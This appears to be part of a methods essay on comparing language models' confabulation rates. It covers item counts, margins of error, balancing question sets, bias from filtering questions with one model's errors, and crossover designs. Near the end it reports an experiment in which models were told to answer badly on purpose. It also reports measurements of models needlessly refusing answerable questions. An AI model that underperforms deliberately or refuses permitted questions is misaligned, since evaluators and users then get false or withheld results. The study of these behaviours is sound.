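| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | All plausible inventions | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
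| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and over (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A researcher who tested only theoretical impossibilities would conclude that large models are far more reliable than small ones. With only invented JavaScript and Rust packages, the same researcher would find that size makes little difference. Ten of the twelve requests for invented JavaScript packages fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, and items like that can hardly rank anybody. (Size may not be the whole explanation for either pattern, because the models up to 32B ran in a compressed form and the larger ones did not.)

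Individual models also depart from the pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, wrote code for all 22 invented JavaScript and Rust packages. For one called dotenv-vault-lite, it supplied installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3 went wrong on half of the 22. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B had the same overall confabulation rate, 46%, but the larger model's rate was slightly lower on theory (26% against 30%) and about the same on plausible inventions (80% against 79%).

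### How many items does a comparison need?

Dasu and colleagues' figures give a rough answer. A yes-or-no outcome with rate *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.248 when *p* is 54%. The unexplained 51% of that variance is 0.127. With one reply to each of *n* items, the 95% margin on the difference between two models is therefore about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.127/*n*).

| Shared items | Margin on the difference |
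|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 270 | ±6 points |

With ten items, a researcher could tell MiniMax-M3 (23%) from CodeLlama 7B (90%), but not reliably from DeepSeek-V3.2 (53%). Even with all 270 items, only three of the 16 gaps between neighbours in the ranking are clearly larger than the margin of error. Narrowing that margin to ±5 points would take about 390 items, and ±2 points would take about 2,400. If the questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 behaved like these items, its 3,000 questions would leave a margin of nearly 2 points on a difference in overall error rates.

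These margins are approximate. They use one average variance, 0.127, for all pairs of models, although models with very high or very low rates vary less. That figure also combines the interactions with chance variation in the replies, because each model answered each request once and in one wording. The earlier illustration split it evenly between the two, but the true split is unknown, and it determines how much repeats help. With ten items, 100 repeats of each would narrow the margin from ±31 points to ±3 if all the variance were chance, but would not narrow it at all if the variance were all model-by-item interaction.

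The formula also assumes independent items, which is a more serious problem. Dasu and colleagues wrote their requests in 24 categories, with 6 to 20 in each. Once a researcher has seen DeepSeek-V3.2 accept ten invented JavaScript packages, the eleventh adds little information. A researcher who tests a hundred may learn a great deal about how the model handles invented packages but very little about confabulation in general. Survey statisticians allow for clustered items by dividing the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With about 11 requests per category and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 270 requests would be worth about 90 independent ones, and the margin would grow from ±6 points to about ±10.

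In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) sent models a single prompt, "biography of Martin Monperrus", and counted the false statements about himself in each reply. He reports 29 models in the abstract but lists 33 in the table. Thirteen of the 33 made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro Preview four, Grok 4 nine and gpt-oss 20B at least ten.

The marking has a rare advantage because Monperrus knows where he did his doctorate and can spot a false detail that an outside checker would miss. He also argues that a little-known person is more typical of ordinary requests than a celebrity. But the test has only one item, one wording and one reply per model, so it cannot be used to estimate any of the variances in the formula.

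The many facts in a biography do not make up for this, because they depend on one another. A model that has learned nothing about Monperrus is likely to get his university, thesis and awards all wrong, or to abstain from all of them. Several of the models with no errors used phrases such as "I don't have", which suggests that some of them said little. gpt-oss 20B made the most errors and wrote the longest reply, eight times the length of the shortest, which came from GPT-5 nano and had no errors. Monperrus concludes that a reply without hallucinations is achievable, and his data support that for this request. They cannot show that GPT-5 mini confabulates less than Gemini 3 Pro Preview about little-known people. Monperrus names a test with more researchers as the next step.

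### Does one wording stand for the rest?

In the formula, only increasing *v* reduces the error from the model-by-wording interaction. With one wording, this error is as large for 10,000 items as for ten. How much it matters depends on the size of the interaction, and the evidence on that is mixed so far.

Dasu and colleagues placed each of their requests in one of ten frames. Models wrote ungrounded code for 64% of requests framed as material for internal documentation, compared with 44% of those framed as a quick question and 43% of those framed as a remark from someone learning the language. The documentation rate was 21 points higher than the rate for those two frames, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34. The researchers suggest that models are less likely to object to a request that sounds like approved, routine work.

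This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each request appeared in only one frame, so the frames were tested on different requests, with just 23 in the documentation frame. The order of the frames stayed the same after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the category of request, but they still call the analysis observational. They also picked out frames from opposite ends of a list of ten, which tends to exaggerate a gap. The 21-point gap is an average over 17 models, and they do not report whether some models were more sensitive to framing than others. If a frame raised every model's rate equally, the ranking would not change. In Jung and Gonen's results on invented terms, a ranking did reverse when the question changed from whether a term exists to what it means.

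On multiple-choice tests, prompts that give a model nearly the same overall accuracy can still yield different answers to particular questions. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) call this *prompt multiplicity* in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, which tested 16 models on eight benchmarks while varying the prompt structure, for example by shuffling the answer options. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Pythia-12B got 28.2% right, and this figure varied by only about 0.4 points between prompt structures, but its answers to half of the questions changed with the prompt. For Bloom-7.1B, the share was 56%.

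In the formula, such changes mostly belong in the residual. A new prompt turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and over thousands of questions the two nearly cancel out. One prompt may therefore be enough to compare overall rates on a large benchmark. With ten questions, the changes are less likely to cancel out. Because individual answers change with the prompt, it is also unsafe to use a single prompt to say which facts a model gets wrong.

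The share of changeable answers should not be read as a general property of language models. Ganesh and colleagues count a question if any two prompts disagree on it, so the share can only rise as they try more prompts. The models behind these Med-HALT results are old and scored below 30% accuracy, and a model that is mostly guessing can be expected to change its answers when the options move. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the share for Pythia-12B and Bloom-7.1B was under 20%, and the models more often gave the same wrong answer every time.

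Messing also found that wording mattered little on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after he excluded one of five wordings. With three models, 200 questions and the other four wordings, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Effects involving wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score, and differences between questions accounted for about 80%. He excluded the fifth wording, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of its replies were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had kept it and counted those replies as wrong, the share due to wording would have been 70%.

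Messing had a good reason to exclude that prompt, since it changed the required format of the answer. But the exclusion shows that σ²(model × wording) is undefined until someone decides which wordings count as versions of the same request. The questions people ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar book vary much more than four polite variants of an exam instruction, and some presuppose that the book exists. A researcher who wants to generalise to real users has to sample from the wordings those users choose.

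The error can be substantial when the range of possible wordings is broad. Messing reanalysed the results of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The models had attempted the tasks under six *harnesses*, the programs that supply a model's instructions and tools, and he treated each harness as a wording. The model-by-harness interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so a comparison of two models under a single harness has a margin of about ±10 points even with unlimited tasks. The leaderboard's intervals account only for variation between repeat runs of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

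### What repeats are good for

Repeating a prompt matters most when a model is about equally likely to give either of two answers. According to HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), researchers asked ChatGPT whether more than 700 scientific claims were true or false, repeating each question ten times in identical words. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

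For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several of them said 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

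Gemini also made an error in a reply from 4 August, when it gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026. Most of the chatbots gave correct figures. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken a running total up to 1 August and subtracted the arrivals in July, so its figure still included arrivals on 1 August. A test on that date alone would have marked Gemini down for this question, but a test on another date might not have.

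Asking once a day for ten weeks also captures variation that 70 requests in one afternoon would miss, because search results change, developers update their products, and facts go out of date. DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Generalizability theory would treat the day as a separate source of variance, and a comparison run on one day samples that source only once.

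Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions produced about 1,540 replies per chatbot, but to only 22 questions. A chatbot that happens to be weak on English football and asylum payments would look worse than it is, however many days the test ran. The Open Data Institute compared models on more than 22,000 computer-generated questions about British public services. That design is better suited to a claim about public-service questions in general, provided that the generated questions resemble the ones people ask, while Full Fact's is better for testing whether a chatbot gives the same answer from day to day.

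When the number of requests is limited, adding new items usually improves the accuracy of an overall rate more than repeating or rewording existing ones. Messing compared ways to allocate the same number of requests on MMLU. Asking each question three times, which covered only a third as many questions, led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from an allocation based on the estimated variances. Under that allocation, requests went to new questions first and to additional wordings only when the questions ran out.

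### When whole benchmarks are the sample

A researcher can combine several benchmarks to avoid relying on one kind of item, but the same arithmetic then applies to benchmarks as to items. Two published tests of chatbots on US election questions gave very different results. NPR reports that 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a rate of nearly 36% from a study by the company Forum AI. The tests differed in their questions, chatbots, months and marking methods, so nobody can say how much of the gap each accounts for.

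Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how well a combined score holds up. He tested six models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, common misconceptions, excessive refusal and *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The models answered directly and through three *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a question among several requests. After leaving out one model with missing data, Gringras calculated a *generalizability coefficient*:

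*G* = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(error)]

Here the error is the variance in a model's average score due to the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds. A coefficient near 1 means that a different set of benchmarks and scaffolds would produce nearly the same differences between models, while one near 0 means that the differences come from the particular set used. Gringras obtained 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

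Gringras's figures imply that lasting differences between models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, compared with about 4.5 for the error. Most of the error came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. The full study had 60,112 scored replies, but more replies on the same four benchmarks could not have removed that error. He estimates that twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to 0.51.

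The effect of one scaffold clearly depended on the model, an example of interaction. This scaffold breaks a question into parts and often drops the answer options in the process. On the same sycophancy items, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaged over the two models, the effect would have been almost zero.

The interval is so wide because it rests on five models, and it is compatible with either a useless composite or a very good one. Three of the four benchmarks also have little to do with invented facts. A composite of confabulation tests might be more consistent, since its parts would have more in common. When Gringras dropped the sycophancy benchmark, the coefficient rose to 0.58, although the interval still ran from 0 to 0.87. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 switch order between AA-Omniscience and HalluHard, so confabulation tests may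 not agree with each other either.

### When a few prompts are enough

A small test can still support claims that are not about a population of prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2's instructions for installing dotenv-vault-lite are enough to prove that the model can invent a package and recommend it without warning. For a company worried about attackers who register the names that models invent, one such reply is reason to act. Finding no errors in a small test does not prove that a model cannot make them, since a model that makes none on ten independently drawn items could still have a true error rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

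Sometimes the few prompts tested are also the only ones of interest. Whether a voter needs identification is an important question, and Full Fact can report that a chatbot answered it wrongly without treating it as a sample. A firm that will send every document to a model with the same instruction does not need to average over other instructions. Messing cites a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of items, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population from which they came. For a fixed set, differences between items are part of the result, so the margin of error only needs to cover random variation in the replies.

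MiniMax-M3 wrote ungrounded code for 23% of Dasu and colleagues' 270 requests and Qwen3-Coder-Next for 27%, a difference of about eleven requests. MiniMax-M3 therefore did better on those requests in this run. But the margin of error is at least ±6 points, so the result doesn't show which model is more likely to write ungrounded code for a new impossible request.

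## How is a set of questions balanced so that it favours no family?

Adding items narrows the margin of error around the difference between two models, but it cannot correct a set that favours one family. If the items are unusually easy for Gemini, using ten thousand of them will only make its unearned lead look more certain. Difficulty that affects every model equally doesn't bias the comparison, so balance matters most for properties that affect some families more than others.

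### Seven properties to balance

| Property | What goes wrong if a researcher ignores it |
|---|---|
| Answerable or unanswerable | With only unanswerable questions, a model that declines everything gets a perfect score |
| How widely known the subject is | Famous subjects hide differences in knowledge, and obscure ones favour families with very large models |
| Topic | The family that is strongest in the commonest topic comes first |
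| Language | An English set favours families that trained mostly on English |
| Plausibility of invented names | Crude inventions fool only weak models, and very plausible ones fool nearly all |
| Date relative to training cutoff | Models whose training ended early lose marks on events they could not have learned about |
| Likely presence in training data | A model that trained on the test questions gains a lead that disappears on new ones |

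Error rates vary widely with topic. *HALoGEN* (2025) covers 14 models and 10,923 prompts in nine domains, from programming to summarisation, and reports that even the best models got up to 86% of individual facts wrong, depending on the domain. The plausibility of a name can matter as much. Dasu and colleagues found that models wrote code for 94% of invented npm (JavaScript) packages but only 33% of invented Java interfaces. For the five largest models, the figures were 87% and 15%, so size helped much more with the Java interfaces. The gap between packages and interfaces may partly exist because anyone can publish an npm package under almost any free name, so an odd name is weak evidence that a package is fake.

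Researchers disagree about how recent the questions should be. OpenAI's SimpleQA includes only questions that were answerable by 31 December 2023, which is fair to any model whose training data runs at least that far. Jackson and colleagues estimated when the answer to each AA-Omniscience question first became public, and they accept that models with early cutoffs score lower, because recent knowledge is useful. The effect is small in their set, where fewer than 2% of questions became answerable in 2025. Their approach suits a comparison of knowledge, but in a comparison of how often models invent answers, a model should abstain from questions about events after its cutoff, because it cannot answer them.

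All the questions in AA-Omniscience are in English, and many of their sources come from the US and the UK, so its ranking can't show whether Qwen confabulates less than GPT when people ask in Chinese.

Leaked questions are harder to detect, because most developers do not publish their training data. Bang and colleagues avoid the problem by generating new questions for each evaluation. Scores then have to stay stable across versions of the test, or a difference between two models may come from the questions each was given. A researcher who tests all the models at once can give them the same new questions. Another option is to commission documents about imaginary people and places, which no model can have read.

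### Selection against one family

Test writers usually want difficult questions, and a quick way to find them is to keep the ones an existing model gets wrong. This inflates that model's error rate. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that if a model ever makes mistakes, someone can collect a test on which it scores zero, so its absolute score on such a test doesn't measure its ability.

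SimpleQA is a milder and much better-known case. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid trainers wrote its 4,326 questions. For each question, the trainer looked at four replies from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. All four replies came from versions of GPT-4 until near the end, when GPT-3.5 supplied one of them to make the questions slightly easier. Abstentions did not count as wrong, so trainers could not keep a question if every reply was either correct or an abstention, even if Claude would have confabulated.

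Wei and colleagues tested Claude models as a check. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, answered 36.1% wrongly and abstained on the rest. They concluded from Claude's low accuracy that the set is probably hard for leading models in general. This is good evidence that the questions aren't hard only for GPT models, but it doesn't show that the selection left the gap between the two models unchanged. Showing that would require testing both models on the questions the trainers discarded.

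The size of the bias depends on how far the models' errors coincide. Suppose models A and B each err on a share *q* of the candidate questions, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. If a researcher keeps only the questions that A got wrong, A's error rate on the same replies is 100%, and B's is

*q* + ρ(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 40% and ρ at 0.5, B errs on 70% of the kept questions, so two equally reliable models appear 30 points apart. If an equally reliable model from A's family has errors that correlate at 0.8 with A's, it errs on 88%. The kept questions are therefore also biased against other models in A's family. Asking A the questions again would lower its error rate, because some of its chance errors would not recur, but its stable errors would remain.

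Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias with 18 language models. They filtered four datasets with each model in turn, removing the questions that were easy for it, and then ranked all the models on what was left. A model almost always fell in the ranking when the filter used the same base model, typically by several places, and it never rose. The choice of filter also changed the order of unrelated models. Stronger filters left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the rankings depended more on disputed answers. The models were tiny by current standards and the tasks did not involve invented facts, so the effect may differ in size for chat assistants.

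Filtering can also make a set too easy for a model from another family. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that it can remove coverage of whole skills that the filtering model has mastered. If GPT-4 did the filtering and knew film casts well, it would tend to remove questions about films, and the set would not detect that another family's model invents actors.

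Later test writers have filtered questions using models from several makers. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This treats OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike but may favour other makers, such as DeepSeek and xAI, whose models weren't used in the filtering. Haas and colleagues work at Google, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on their set. It also came first on the original, with almost the same score, so their changes probably don't explain its lead.

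Haas and colleagues made other corrections that affect balance. The original contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of all its answers were dates, which would penalise any family weak on dates. They also removed 809 questions whose sources came from publishers that restrict the web crawlers of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. They did so to respect the publishers' wishes, but it also helps with balance, because a publisher that blocks one company's crawler and admits another's gives the second company's models a better chance of learning the answer.

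Jackson and colleagues checked the difficulty of their questions against models from many laboratories, but GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions. They acknowledge that the phrasing may suit models related to GPT-5. The evidence so far suggests that this kind of bias is small. In *BenchBench* (2026), most families were slightly more accurate on their own questions than on those from other families. Grok did about equally well on both, and Claude and Qwen3 did worse on their own. These gaps are hard to interpret because a family that writes harder questions will appear to do badly on its own.

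A researcher can check for filtering bias afterwards by comparing families that took part in the filtering with families that did not. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, includes this check. Only two of the five filtering families scored clearly above the others, and both were already known for strong safety training. This is evidence against a bias shared by all five, but a bias in favour of those two would have produced the same result.

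### Controls that expose mere refusal

*Control items* are answerable questions that resemble the unanswerable ones as closely as possible. Examples include the 91 edited requests in Dasu and colleagues' coding test and the control items in Lech Mazur's open benchmark of how models answer questions about documents. MeshKore's *confabulations* (2026), an entry in a software directory, identifies the benchmark's original source as a GitHub repository under the account lechmazur, last active on 7 August 2025.

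Mazur gives each model a recent article and a question about it. The article does not contain the answer to 201 of the questions, and the *confabulation rate* is the share of these that the model answers anyway. Language models proposed the questions, but many turned out to have an answer in the text, so Mazur had a human check every question that was kept. A second set has 2,612 difficult questions whose answers are in the articles. The *non-response rate* is the share of these for which the model responds that it found no answer. These were some of the results in August 2025.

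| Model | Confabulation rate | Non-response rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.3% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (with reasoning) | 2.5% | 31.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 38.1% | 3.5% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.8% | 27.8% | 22.8% |

R1 and Llama 3.3 did similarly well on the unanswerable questions, but Llama also declined 28% of the questions it could have answered from the text, compared with 8% for R1, so R1 was much better at telling the two kinds apart. Claude Opus 4.1 had one of the three lowest confabulation rates of the 66 models, but it declined almost a third of the answerable questions. A model that declined every question would average 50% across the two rates, worse than any model on the list.

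The second set detects needless refusals but not wrong answers, so it does not penalise a model that misreads the article and answers confidently. For the first set, Mazur reduced human checking by keeping questions on which at least one model had confabulated, and warns that the rates are therefore higher than in ordinary use. The 201 questions were complete by February 2025, so GPT-5, released that August, cannot have influenced the selection. Older models may have, which would put them at a disadvantage.

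### Questions that one family knows and another does not

A set of questions balanced for topic and fame can still include some whose answers one model knows and another does not. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how much the knowledge of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B overlapped. They asked each model every question six times and counted it as knowing the answer if all six responses were correct, and as not knowing it if none were. On Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google, each model knew 31% to 35% of the answers. Of the answers that at least one model in a pair knew, both knew about 64%, so each model lacked roughly 22% of what the other knew. On the easier TriviaQA, both knew about 82%, and each lacked about 10% of what the other knew.

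Simhi and colleagues then looked for errors that models made despite knowing the answer. They asked the known questions again with different instructions, some of which only told the model to be truthful. Llama, which had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, now said Arctic fox. Such errors, which resemble what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, occurred on 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. To test whether these errors differ from those made without knowledge, they adjusted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers, without supplying any facts. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge, but only 5% to 7% of those made without it.

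The errors that models made despite knowing the answer rarely fell on the same questions. Among questions that both models in a pair knew, the overlap was between 0.09 and 0.16 on the same scale. Independent errors would give an overlap of about 0.02 to 0.07, so the models share some weak points, though not many. Chance and wording account for part of the mismatch, because even a single model's errors under two kinds of instruction had an overlap of only 0.29 to 0.47. All three models are small, and larger ones may share more knowledge.

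These results suggest two ways to balance a set. **Balancing by content** means giving every model the same questions, spread evenly over topics and levels of fame. The resulting rates reflect both what each model has learned and how readily it guesses, which is the combination that matters to someone choosing a model. **Balancing by measured knowledge** means testing each model first, then giving it equal numbers of questions whose answers it has and has not learned. Simhi and colleagues recommend building such a set for each model. This separates lack of knowledge from a tendency to guess, but the models no longer receive the same questions, so differences in difficulty do not cancel out. A model with more knowledge also gets more obscure questions in its unknown half, and models may guess more or less readily on those.

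A researcher can get most of the benefit of both by giving all models the same large pool of questions and sorting the questions afterwards. With models like these, 1,000 questions from Natural Questions would yield about 240 that both models know, 70 that only the first knows, 70 that only the second knows and 620 that neither reliably knows. The researcher can use the 620 to compare how often the models guess when both lack the answer, and the 240 to compare how often they make errors despite knowing the answer. The replies used for sorting should be separate from those used for scoring. Otherwise, if a model got a known question wrong by chance, the question would move to its unknown group and the error would disappear from the comparison on known questions.

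### Floor and ceiling effects

A perfectly balanced set can still fail to separate the models if it is too easy or too hard. Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation* describes a test in which the German infection-research centre asked 57 models about 200 invented species names. The weakest models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of about 65% of the names, while the leading models claimed it for at most one name (0.5%). Because the leading models' scores are all close to zero, a *floor effect*, the test distinguishes them from weak models but not from each other. Even a model with no errors on 200 names could have a true rate of up to 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

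One remedy is to count smaller errors. When Helmholtz HZI also counted replies that claimed limited knowledge of an invented species, the range widened to between 0.5% and 92%. Its graded score gives 3 points for declining, 2 for claiming limited knowledge, 1 for moderate and 0 for extensive. The average score is more sensitive, but it can be the same for models that behave differently. A model that claims limited knowledge of every species averages 2, and so does one that declines two-thirds of the time and claims extensive knowledge of the rest.

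The opposite problem, a *ceiling effect*, occurs when nearly every reply is an error. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote daily anecdotes about Renze's life. They received a template, two sample days and a quotation, but not her records. Language models then searched her memoirs and other writing for support for each anecdote. An anecdote failed if they found none, which does not prove that it was false. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 both failed on all 60 sampled days, and the 2025 models that wrote the original entries failed on 59.

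The test could not have shown whether one of the two newer models is more prone to confabulate, because neither had any realistic chance of producing a true anecdote. The detailed labels suggest a possible difference. The raters found a real setting or person in 14 of Claude's 60 invented scenes but in only one of GPT-5.4's, although they often disagreed about that category. When Renze gave GPT-5.4 excerpts from her records, its failure rate fell to 83%. Tests that provide that much information could show a difference between models.

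Dropping questions that are too easy or too hard avoids floors and ceilings, but it brings back selection bias if the choice is based on results from the models being compared. It is safer to test the questions on models from families outside the comparison and adjust the difficulty of a whole group of questions, for instance by making all its invented names more plausible.

### A small balanced set

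Suppose a researcher wants to compare two model families on novels, medicines, court cases and software packages. She writes ten questions for each combination of topic, answerability and familiarity, giving 4 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 160 questions. The unanswerable half asks about invented things, which nobody is familiar with, so she has to define familiarity for those questions by the context around the invented item.

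| Novels | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | A novel that millions have read | A real novel with few readers |
| Unanswerable | An invented novel credited to a famous author | An invented novel credited to an obscure author |

Before she freezes the set, she should run these checks:

1. Search catalogues and the web for every invented name, and remove any that turn out to be real.
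2. Confirm each answer in two independent sources, and check that no other answer is defensible.
3. Look for near-duplicates and for questions that rely on the same source.
4. Compare the length, wording and type of answer across the groups, so that a model cannot recognise an invented item by its style.
5. Confirm that every answer was public before the earliest training cutoff among the models.
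6. Record which models helped to write or filter the questions, and replace any that a model in the comparison selected.
7. Try the set on models from other families, and revise any group in which nearly all or nearly none of the replies are wrong.

The number of items limits what she can conclude. If the items vary as much as Dasu and colleagues' coding requests, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about ±11 points for the 80 unanswerable questions, ±16 for the 40 at one level of familiarity and ±31 for a single group of ten. She can detect a large difference on invented things in general, but she can't tell which family is better on invented medicines.

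### Matching real use

A reasonable objection is that nobody's real questions look like this. Half of the set is unanswerable, while most people ask mainly about things that exist. The researcher can correct for this without writing a new set. She takes a sample of real requests, sorts them into the same groups, and multiplies each group's error rate by its share of the traffic:

reweighted rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + *w*₄*p*₄,

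where each *w* is a group's share of real requests and each *p* is the model's error rate on it. Here is an example with made-up rates and the four topics combined, so that each group has 40 items.

| Group | Share of traffic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, familiar | 75% | 2% | 5% |
| Answerable, unfamiliar | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Unanswerable, familiar | 2% | 50% | 20% |
| Unanswerable, unfamiliar | 3% | 40% | 10% |
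| **Equal weights** | | **26.8%** | **16.3%** |
| **Weighted by traffic** | | **6.7%** | **10.5%** |

Model B confabulates less on the balanced set, but A would give its users fewer false answers because it knows more about the things they ask about most. If the two models' errors are independent, the margin is about ±8 points for the difference on the balanced set and about ±7 for the difference weighted by real use. The evidence that A is better in real use is therefore weak. Three-quarters of the weighted result depends on 40 questions. With 400 questions in the first group and 200 in the second, the margin on the weighted difference would shrink to about ±2.6 points.

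The same arithmetic can reverse positions in Mazur's ranking. His average gives equal weight to answerable and unanswerable questions, and ranks GPT-5 first among the 66 models and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o 48th. If only 5% of a company's questions had no answer in its documents, the weighted error rates would be about 9.9% for GPT-5 and 5.2% for GPT-4o. These rates still count an invented answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. If a law firm counted an invented answer as ten times worse, as it might, GPT-5 would lead again, with a penalty score of about 15 against 22 for GPT-4o (lower is better).

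Reweighting works only if the questions in each group resemble the real requests that the group represents. It also can't make up for groups the researcher left out. If a fifth of real requests are in Spanish and the questions are all in English, no choice of weights will show how often either model confabulates in Spanish.

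## What does a crossover design add, and how is one run?

After writing the questions, a researcher must decide which model gets which question, in what wording and in what order. Medical researchers comparing two treatments face the same choice. They can give each treatment to a different group of patients, or give every patient both treatments in turn, which is called a *crossover design*. A test of language models can keep this design's main advantage and avoid most of its main weakness.

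### The AB/BA trial

In the simplest crossover trial, half the patients, chosen at random, take treatment A and then treatment B, and the other half take B and then A. Each patient is their own control, so a patient who is sicker than the rest lowers the results for both treatments equally. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover trial can in theory be as precise as a trial with separate groups while using half as many patients. It usually needs even fewer, because two measurements on one person tend to differ less than measurements on two people.

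The main threat is *carryover*, an effect of the first treatment that persists while the patient is on the second. Suppose A is a drug and B a placebo. Let τ be the drug's true benefit, π the amount by which patients do better in the second period whatever they take, and *c* the part of the drug's benefit that persists into the placebo period. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* uses a model with these terms. The average difference between a patient's result on A and on B is then

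- τ − π − *c* for patients who took A first, and
- τ + π for patients who took B first.

The mean of the two is τ − *c*/2, so rotating the order has removed the period effect but not the carryover. If the drug's whole benefit persists, the estimate will be half the true benefit.

### Why a test for carryover is a weak safeguard

Researchers try to prevent carryover by leaving a gap, called a *washout*, between the treatments. Some then test whether the gap was long enough. *Clinical trial of insulin-like growth factor-1 in Phelan-McDermid syndrome* did this with ten patients by adding up each patient's measurements from the two periods and comparing the sums between the two treatment orders. Every patient had received both treatments, so without carryover the sums should be about equal.

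These sums include all the differences between patients that the treatment comparison subtracts, so the test for carryover is much less sensitive than the test for a treatment effect. For example, a trial might have an 80% chance of detecting the drug's benefit, with a correlation of 0.5 between two measurements on the same patient. If the whole benefit carries over and halves the estimate, the carryover test has only about a 13% chance of coming out significant. *SmartWalkCoach* (Zhang, Purwanto and colleagues, 2026) reports no evidence of carryover in a crossover study of a walking app, but the study had 12 participants and could have missed a fairly large carryover.

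Using the carryover test to choose the analysis also raises the false-positive rate. In *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, the plan was to test for carryover first and, if it was significant, to compare the treatments using the first period alone. This is called a *two-stage analysis*. The carryover test also uses the first-period measurements, so a chance imbalance between the groups tends to make both results significant. With the same correlation of 0.5, and with neither carryover nor any benefit from the drug, about half of the trials that find significant carryover at the 5% level will then find a spurious treatment effect. The overall false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 7.4%. The statistician Peter Freeman drew attention to this flaw in 1989, and Stephen Senn has long advised researchers to rely on an adequate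 washout instead of a test. *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials*, a review of trials published in December 2000, found that few crossover trials reported how they dealt with carryover.

### Items in place of patients

In a comparison of language models, the items correspond to patients and the models to treatments. Drug A may have lasting effects on a patient, but a question about *The Ferryman's Arithmetic* doesn't change when model A answers it. As long as each request has a fresh session, every model can receive every item, which is called a *crossed design*, without a washout period or a carryover term.

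The same model can also receive one item under several conditions. In *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli (2026) gave two Llama models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions under seven instructions, one to answer honestly and six to do badly. The experiment produced 29,600 replies, including those to control prompts on a subset of the questions. Each reply came from a separate session, so the model's earlier answers were not in its context. A human volunteer who had already answered a question honestly would remember it when asked to get it wrong.

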